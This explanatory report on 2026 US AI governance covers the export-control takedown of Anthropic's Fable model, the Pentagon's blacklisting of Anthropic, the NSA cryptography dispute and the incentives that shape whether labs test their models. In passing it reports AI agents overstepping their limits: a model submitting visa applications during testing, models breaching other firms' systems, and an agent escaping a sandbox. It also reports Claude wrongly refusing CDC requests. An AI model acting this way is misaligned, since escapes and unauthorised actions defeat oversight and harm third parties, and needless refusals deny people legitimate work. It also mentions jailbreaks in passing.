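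The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives Americans a right to many government records. It reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the White House cyber office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

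CAISI could have supplied some of the missing information, but in June, the month of the Fable directive, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. The public therefore learned CAISI's opinion of Fable's safeguards from Anthropic, whose product CAISI had tested. In November, two former officials described the White House's informal place in the centre's chain of command. This arrangement could also let political staff influence what CAISI tests or how it describes the results. There is no public evidence that they have changed a finding, but outsiders cannot check because the reports are unpublished.

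Britain was affected too, through the White House's request in September that UK AISI wait its turn.

### A task force and an accord

On 29 September Trump met more than a dozen technology executives and announced an accord with AI companies. He wanted "tremendous self-regulation", while Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, talked of "consequences" for companies that fell short, according to *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026). Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the accord, but Amazon and Microsoft did not. It contains no penalties, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

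The administration also created a task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, to unify its AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and it has 120 days to advise the president. Its members disagree about how much oversight AI needs. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Bessent and Wiles had privately encouraged some oversight, while Emil Michael of the Pentagon, a vice chair, was wary of anything that might slow development. By then Google had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in submitting a top model for the Commerce Department's review.

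The group began work quickly. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. On 3 December the group met the six companies and agreed dates for promises that previously had none.

By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews whether the company is keeping its promises. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

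These dates improve on most of the promises companies made to the White House in 2023, because anyone will be able to check in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. The promise also covers outside audits, which California dropped from SB 53 after the industry objected. Meta refused to sign Europe's Code, which demands outside assessors, but has now accepted outside auditors in principle. However, the deadlines do not specify what an auditor must examine, how much access it will get, or whether anybody outside the company will read its report. A company could meet the deadline equally well by hiring a cautious accounting firm to review its paperwork or by giving expert testers its unreleased models.

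Scott Kupor, another vice chair, believes that audits and reports to company boards can be as effective as traditional oversight because of securities law. A board that hides an auditor's warning from investors may face expensive lawsuits, which gives directors a reason to read the reports, particularly at listed companies such as Google's parent, Meta and Nvidia. But securities law protects people who buy shares, so a risk that falls mainly on the public, such as a model that helps somebody attack a hospital, matters under that law only to the extent that it also threatens the company's value.

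### The case for secrecy and speed

The government has good reasons to keep parts of its review secret. If it published a hacking benchmark, hostile states could learn which abilities American agencies fear most, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. A detailed account of a jailbreak is close to a set of instructions for repeating it. Companies would also be less willing to hand over unreleased products if rivals could learn about them from the testers. In the June order, the government promises to protect the companies' confidential information and intellectual property.

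There is also a case for speed. The public was already using the model when officials heard about the Fable jailbreak, and an ordinary rule with public notice would have taken months, while the letter worked the same evening. Kupor argues more generally that fixed rules could be out of date almost as soon as officials wrote them, and would have unintended effects. This is a reasonable worry about thresholds and test methods, because models improve so quickly.

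Security is a much weaker reason to hide the procedure. The government could say who decides, how long a review lasts, what "state-of-the-art" means and how a company can appeal, without revealing anything useful to a hacker. The 28 organisations accepted that the government might need to withhold some passages. The European Union publishes its Code of Practice while companies' safety reports to the AI Office can stay confidential, so a government can publish its rules without disclosing sensitive details.

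The administration shut off foreign access to Fable in one evening but took 18 days to restore it. A published procedure with a review deadline would have let the government act just as fast and given Anthropic and its customers some idea of when the matter would end.

### How voluntary was the cooperation?

The May testing agreements were voluntary and the 12 June directive was an order, but the GPT-5.6 launch is harder to classify as either.

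OpenAI called its decision voluntary, and it was already showing the model to officials before Fable went offline, so it would probably have cooperated to some extent anyway. But less than two weeks before OpenAI agreed to a customer list it disliked, the government had forced a rival's models off the market. Officials said the rival had refused to pause, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused too, even without a letter of its own.

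Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, made the threat explicit to Congress in July. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. The order says that its framework is voluntary, but because of this threat, the 30-day review is not voluntary in practice for a closed model with strong hacking abilities.

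The threat of export controls has limits. The controls do not forbid sales to Americans, and they made Fable unavailable to everyone only because Anthropic could not separate its American users from the rest. A developer that checked its customers' citizenship could keep selling to Americans. The legal theory might also fail in court, and companies have some influence over policy, having helped to get the order's window cut from 90 days to 30.

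The administration has put far less pressure on companies' internal safety practices. A signatory without an auditor on 31 December will have broken a public promise, but the accord sets no penalty. By contrast, a company that refuses to hold back a powerful model could immediately lose its foreign customers.

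## What happens when a company refuses what a government asks?

The military wanted Anthropic to drop two safeguards. Anthropic refused, and the Trump administration ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon three months before the export-control directive took Fable 5 offline. In December, news reports said the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked AI companies to pause their code-breaking research, and Anthropic and OpenAI publicly defended their work on cryptography.

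### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had also vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support Top Secret work.

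Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But their terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. These safeguards existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means to enforce them.

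In the autumn of 2025, during talks with Anthropic about a new military platform for Claude, the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email for three months with Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary. Amodei thought Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. He repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier.

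On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" and ban Claude as a danger to the military, or requisition Claude as essential under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

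Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

### What the label did

The government usually gives the "supply-chain risk" label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). In early March, Hegseth applied it to Anthropic under two laws. One, from 2010, defines the risk as sabotage or subversion of a national security system by an adversary. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also lets the government exclude suppliers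 it considers risky.

The Treasury, the State Department, the health department and many other agencies stopped using Claude within about a week. A nuclear security agency told its teams to pause any work that used it. Anthropic's executives said the blacklisting could cost the company billions of dollars, The Jerusalem Post reported.

Yet officials kept working with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received Hegseth's formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here". The Next Web reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring despite the blacklist. It is hard to believe that the government seriously feared sabotage by Anthropic while using the company's most powerful hacking tool.

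### Two courts disagree

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the two designations rested on different laws. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the blacklisting that month and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. She found that the administration had punished the company for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She also found that the administration had denied Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand and that Hegseth had gone beyond what the 2010 law allows.

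The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the bans. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government later backed away from this claim because Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government's remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

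The case under the 2018 law went to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). In April three judges declined to suspend the designation. They thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in Claude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

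Lin's ruling set aside the designation under the 2010 law, but the one under the 2018 law still stands. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. This is why Michael could say, after losing in California, that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

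On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the September ruling for relying on a dictionary at key points, when Congress's own words show that it had other threats in mind. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. That prediction is based on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

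### What the other companies signed

Claude had been the only AI tool the Pentagon allowed in classified settings. By early May, SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google had signed agreements to supply models for classified systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

The terms are less clear. Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so the seven companies probably accepted "any lawful use". He also said to Anthropic in February that no other supplier had raised Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI, which announced its deal around the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, had reportedly agreed with the department on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked.

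OpenAI may therefore have accepted broad contract terms and kept some technical safeguards, while Anthropic insisted on contractual limits it had no technical way to enforce. Until somebody publishes the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon gave OpenAI a concession it had refused Anthropic.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can restrict the armed forces, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) adds a practical argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that a supplier with control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for military operations. As an example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call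 the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines, but an officer under attack could hardly wait for an answer.

A company's restrictions can also block legitimate work by accident. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

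Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It argued that a developer knows where its model fails and should be able to refuse uses it considers unsafe. Limiting use to what is "lawful" also offers weak protection where the law is out of date. For example, an agency might legally hold more records on millions of people than any team of analysts could read, but an AI model could search them all.

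The radio station WFMD reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If that is true, the two sides disagreed mainly about who would judge borderline cases. His assurance also supports both sides' arguments, because Anthropic's bans would have barely restricted the military and Anthropic would have risked little by relying on the law.

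Accountability is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from somebody else. This argument was stronger when Claude was the only model in classified systems, because the military could not easily avoid Anthropic's terms. Now that the military has seven other suppliers, one company's refusal hardly limits national policy. Accountability is a much weaker reason to forbid a defence contractor from using Claude in its unrelated civilian business. Thayer himself accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

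### The request to pause cryptography research

News reports in early December said that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause their code-breaking research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government and the companies had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic, and to a lesser extent Google, had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

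VandeHei reports that it is unclear whether every company paused. The request itself is also in dispute. On 8 December, the NSA pushed back on the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

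The companies did accept a good deal of secrecy. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They promised to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

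In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause or mention that anyone had asked for one. They argued that testing gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her point only partly answers the officials' fear of theft, because a spy could give China the work long before China discovered it independently. The statement also does not rule out a partial pause, because the companies did not say how much of the research was continuing.

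Nobody appears to have punished either company. The White House republished their statement approvingly, alongside one in which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, praised cooperation between the companies and the government.

### When the government is the customer

The cryptography dispute roughly fits the common assumption that governments want safeguards and companies resist them, although the companies argue that finding weaknesses early is itself a protection. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic wanted the safeguards and the government, its customer, resisted them. Those safeguards limited what the government itself could do.

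In the spring, while the Pentagon was blacklisting Anthropic for restricting Claude too much, the White House opposed the company's plan to give more organisations access to its Mythos model. In both cases, officials wanted more control over who used a model and for what. VandeHei adds that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" without saying so publicly, though he does not name them.

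Government testing therefore cannot be the only check on frontier models. CAISI's mandate mostly concerns dangers from criminals and foreign states, so the centre has little reason to examine whether a model would help American officials spy on Americans. The subject would also be awkward for an agency that answers to the same president as those officials.

### What protects a company that refuses

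Any company can turn down a government contract, and Lin noted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. But the Constitution bars officials from retaliating against a company for its speech, and it usually requires them to give the company notice and a hearing before they damage its reputation and business. The First Amendment protected Anthropic's public criticism more clearly than its refusal, so a company that refused in private and never spoke about it would probably have a weaker claim.

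The September ruling narrows this protection further. Katsas found that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the 2018 law or the Constitution. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

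Much of the industry shares this worry. The trade groups TechNet and CCIA, which had opposed California's SB 53, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity. The only brief supporting the Pentagon in the Clearinghouse's list came from Thayer. After the ruling, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned of more uncertainty for contractors.

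Even a company that wins in court may not get its customers back. Agencies had long since removed Claude when Lin's final ruling came, six months after the ban. Contractors have reason to avoid Anthropic while the case continues, and lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider dropping its products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

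Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the dispute did not settle whether the government can force an AI company to supply a model without its safeguards. Refusing an informal request, like the one the NSA reportedly made, carries no legal penalty, but the company also has nothing to challenge in court until officials retaliate.

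## Why do companies cooperate or refuse, and what would change their choice?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon and OpenAI accepted a slower launch, both companies had to consider what the government might do to them. More often, a company deciding how thoroughly to test a model worries that a rival may launch first. A small example from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, shows how this worry can keep companies from adopting a safeguard that every one of them would like the whole industry to have.

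### Two companies and one test

Suppose companies A and B are about to launch similar models. Each must decide whether to test fully or skip the tests, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what each would gain, in invented units of profit.

| | B tests fully | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A gains 6, B gains 6 | A gains 2, B gains 9 |
| A skips | A gains 9, B gains 2 | A gains 4, B gains 4 |

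If B tests, A gains 6 by testing and 9 by skipping. If B skips, A gains 2 by testing and 4 by skipping. So A does better by skipping, whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both skip and gain 4 each, although they would have gained 6 each if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A company with good intentions can't solve it alone, because testing while the other skips cuts its gain from 4 to 2.

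An expected penalty above 3 for skipping would make testing the better choice whatever the rival does, because skipping brings a company at most 3 more than testing (9 instead of 6). A penalty between 2 and 3 would deter a company only if its rival skips, since skipping then gains it just 2. One company would therefore test while the other skipped and accepted the penalty.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches the company. For the expected penalty to exceed 3, the fine must exceed 6 if the regulator catches half of offenders, or 30 if it catches one in ten. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for any company large enough to face the law's heaviest duties. The EU's AI Act allows regulators to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of annual turnover, or about eleven days' revenue.

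Unlike in the example, companies launch models repeatedly, so they can respond to what a rival did last time. Suppose each company tests until the other skips testing, then skips at every later launch. A company that skips first gains an extra 3 once and loses 2 at every later launch. Testing is then the better choice if the company values each launch at least 60% as much as the one before it. This works only if companies can see whether their rivals tested. A company will also care little about later launches if it expects the first firm that builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to win permanently.

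There are also more than two companies, and an American fine would not reach the ones in China. Testing can save a company money by finding a flaw before customers do. The table includes only the companies' gains, not any harm an untested model does to others, so the public may have much more at stake than the difference between 4 and 6.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes a careful company can change the numbers by setting an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes what he did when new recruits had chosen Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and almost without fail, he writes, those companies then became much more interested in the practice. This is plausible in an industry that offers researchers pay packages worth millions, but Amodei is judging his own strategy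 and gives no figures. In the numerical example, testing would have to attract staff, customers or goodwill worth more than 3.

### Other reasons to cooperate or refuse

Companies often cite trade secrets as a reason for keeping outsiders away. Google raised this concern when it criticised the EU's Code of Practice but still signed the Code, as did most of its rivals. Companies therefore seem to treat the risk of leaks more as a reason to negotiate over confidentiality than as a reason to refuse to cooperate.

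Legal exposure is a more serious deterrent. Testing a model creates a record of what the company knew, which anyone the model later harms could use in court. A company has less to hand over if it never tests, although a judge may blame it for not testing. Regulators can also act on what a company discloses. For example, the European Commission sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic after both revealed break-ins by their own models.

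Yet in August 2026 Meta became the third large developer to report that one of its models had breached another company's systems during a safety test, according to Nolan, and Google followed in September. A company's reputation probably suffers less when its rivals have admitted something similar. The first reports may also have led other companies to check their own tests, so they were not necessarily waiting for someone else to go first.

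A company may also cooperate to avoid stricter government control. It can volunteer for tests to make a law seem unnecessary, or support a mild bill in the hope of stopping a strict one. In the United States the threat was more immediate, because the official in charge of export controls had told Congress that he could restrict the models of companies that did not cooperate voluntarily.

Government contracts give companies a reason to please officials, which can lead to stronger or weaker safeguards. The Pentagon used contracts to demand fewer safeguards, and after Anthropic refused, seven of its competitors supplied the military.

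### Do safety rules favour large companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, attributes companies' requests for regulation to self-interest. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that suit it (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Sacks argued that the plan would impose fixed costs that a large developer with a single family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot.

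A $2 million audit would cost 0.02% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, and 20% for one with sales of $10 million.

However, legislators can exempt smaller companies from the heaviest duties, as California did in SB 53, and the main federal bill also scales its requirements by size. The drawback is that small models can be dangerous too, especially when users can download them and remove their safeguards. Sacks's objection is therefore a good argument against making every developer pay for the same audit, but it does little to show that the largest developers shouldn't be audited.

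In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slowdown. The company had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. A slowdown that affected everyone equally could preserve its lead. But a limit on the most capable models would restrict Anthropic first, as the leader, and give its rivals time to catch up.

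The theory of regulatory capture fits the record of the other large companies poorly. In 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, even though many of those laws would presumably have been harder for small competitors to follow. The theory fits the federal review framework of August 2026 better, because officials discussed the framework with only a handful of companies.

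### Slowing down alone

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. In the example, that commitment corresponds to a promise to keep testing even if the rival skips it, and so to accept 2 when the company could have had 4. The example predicts that a company would withdraw such a promise.

In the autumn, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down without waiting for their rivals, which the example does not predict. In September, after an AI agent broke out of a sandbox, an environment meant to contain it, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. The company said this came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic pushed back its release schedule for frontier models and delayed the first stage of training its next one by six weeks, VandeHei and Allen report.

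The most likely explanation is that continuing had become risky for the companies themselves. An escaped agent can damage its developer's own systems and lead to lawsuits. Employees may also have influenced the decisions, since many at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believed their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release. Still, both delays were short, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

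These delays did not satisfy Anthropic's critics. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

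Twelve days after the statement appeared, Amodei defended his company's strategy, though he may not have been replying to it. He admitted "many mistakes" but thought Anthropic's record supported its approach, because the company had at times given up revenue or part of its lead. His position is consistent, since a company can sincerely want everybody to slow down and still race while its competitors do. But that does not answer the charge that Anthropic's own work is dangerous, and outsiders cannot easily check how much money the company gave up.

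### Asking for limits on everybody

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models signed an open letter warning that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit.

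The July letter's request suits people in a prisoner's dilemma, because the tools it asks for could slow their rivals as well as their own employers. It also required little of the signers, since nobody had to slow down until the tools existed. A chief scientist's signature does not commit a company, either. Google and Meta employees signed the letter, but neither company signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security four months later.

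French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the 9 November meeting that produced the Paris Call. The developers that signed promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting the models down, even during training and internal use, which many earlier promises did not cover. Their promise on outside testing is much weaker. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

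OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face were among the companies that signed. Stanciuc lists ten companies and six countries. The Dutch government lists nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaving out the developer Sakana AI. The declaration remained open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), which may explain the extra countries. The United States and China did not sign, although US treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

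Google and Meta, which had signed the White House accord in September, did not sign the French document, perhaps because they preferred to make promises to their home government. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, and Microsoft signed only the French one, so Washington's absence evidently did not stop American companies from joining. The French document's demands cannot explain Google's decision either, because the EU Code it signed in 2025 is far stricter.

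On 30 November, several companies called for limits within hours of each other. Amodei wrote that a legal mandate was "the only way to ensure universal compliance" and proposed a law requiring risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators who work inside AI companies. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and he suggested giving the government the power to stop a training run or a launch.

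OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on thresholds for how far AI may surpass people, and prove that their safeguards work before crossing each one. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation", though about eighteen months earlier Microsoft's lobbyists had been trying to save the ban on state AI laws.

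Companies in a race have good reason to want rules that bind everyone, so these calls may well be sincere. They are also vague on important points. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Brockman is also one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigns for light regulation. A company could show that it is sincere by supporting a specific bill, including its penalties, and continuing to support it while its trade associations lobby for changes.

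### Two federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July, is the most obvious measure that could change companies' choices. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, with more duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Audits would make a company more likely to be caught if it skipped its tests. Because the bill would apply to all the largest American developers, a careful developer would no longer lose customers to a careless American rival.

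Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of Congress, wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models after OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. In mid-September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. By 2 December Congress had passed neither bill. If they don't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

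Preemption is likely to be the main obstacle. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards to replace differing state rules, and critics will ask whether those standards are weaker than the state laws.

The same problem stalled the Great American AI Act, the 269-page draft from which the FRONTIER Act was taken. The draft would give CAISI, the government's testing centre, the job of licensing independent auditors. Developers would have to hire an auditor but could ignore its recommendations, Transformer reports. An auditor could lose its licence for approving careless work. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their accountants, the auditor still has a reason to be lenient.

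By July nobody had formally introduced the draft, and Transformer wrote that the draft's suspension of state laws left it almost no chance of passing in that Congress. The part about licensed auditors could return in a later bill without the suspension.

### A permanent testing centre

The AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill to establish CAISI in law, would make it harder for a president to close the centre, and might reassure companies that the people they deal with this year will still be there next year. It would have little effect on a company that does not want its models tested, because it would not give the centre power to make companies hand them over.

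The main objection is that the bill changes too little. Its $20 million for CAISI was the most that House rules allowed, but the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, an earlier plan for a larger centre, estimated running costs of $67 million to $155 million a year. It also suggested studying whether the centre needed legal powers to obtain models and incident records. Such powers would change a company's choice far more than extra money, because refusing a test would become illegal.

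Some lawmakers also want to move the centre out of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth. They have considered the Energy, Defense and State departments. Defense would be an awkward choice after the dispute over Claude's safeguards.

In the federal review of new models, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the hacking standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money. It also recommends publishing the criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the organisations that get a model early. Companies might cooperate more readily if they knew how officials would judge them, although the extra assessors would add time and expense.

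### Liability and purchasing

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, so skipping tests can be expensive even without inspections. Courts in many countries already hear claims about defective products, and the EU's revised product liability law, which member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt, covers software. The governments that signed the Paris Call recognised a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, but did not propose a specific rule.

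This approach is weakest against the worst disasters. In the units of the example, a 1% chance of causing damage worth 500 has an expected cost of 5, which is enough to make a company test. But a company worth only 100 cannot pay more than that, so its expected cost falls to 1. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers would struggle to price a kind of disaster that has never happened. Victims may also find it hard to prove that a particular model caused the harm.

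Governments could instead refuse to buy AI from companies that do not allow independent testing. In the example, a contract worth more than 3 has the same effect as a penalty above 3 if only companies that test can win it. One precedent is FedRAMP, a US government programme that checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. The proposal for federally funded assessors follows a similar procedure.

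A government can make safeguards a condition of its purchases without creating a new regulator, but this influences only companies that want its business. A government can also use its buying power to weaken safeguards, as the Pentagon did.

### The call for a global framework

These measures would do little about a careless competitor abroad. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. If the framework covered both China and the United States, American companies could no longer argue that caution would let Chinese companies take the lead.

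It is hard to see who would enforce an international agreement on AI safeguards. The United States and China would both have to accept inspections of an industry that each considers vital to its security, and neither signed even the Paris Call, which has no penalties. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* observed in October that even an agreement among the companies alone would be difficult.

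Countries would also need a common way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. This score could help compare models, but it does not directly measure whether a model can break into a hospital's network or escape from its developer.

Smaller agreements may be easier to reach. Amodei wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips, and he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. A hotline could give each government some early evidence of whether the other tells the truth about accidents, though it would not stop anyone from skipping a test.

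## What happens when a product is launched before its safeguards are ready?

A company that launches early may profit while other people bear the harm, including people who never chose to use the product. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began telling Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Since late 2023, several American teenagers had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, and their families sued the developers. In both cases, the companies added their main safeguards only after the harm became public.

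### Sixteen days of image editing on X

Grok has a public account on X. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the launch of Grok's image editing to 29 December 2025. From then on, a user could reply to a photograph with an instruction to alter it, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that a user could now make and post a fake sexual image of somebody with one public reply, when this had previously required finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere else.

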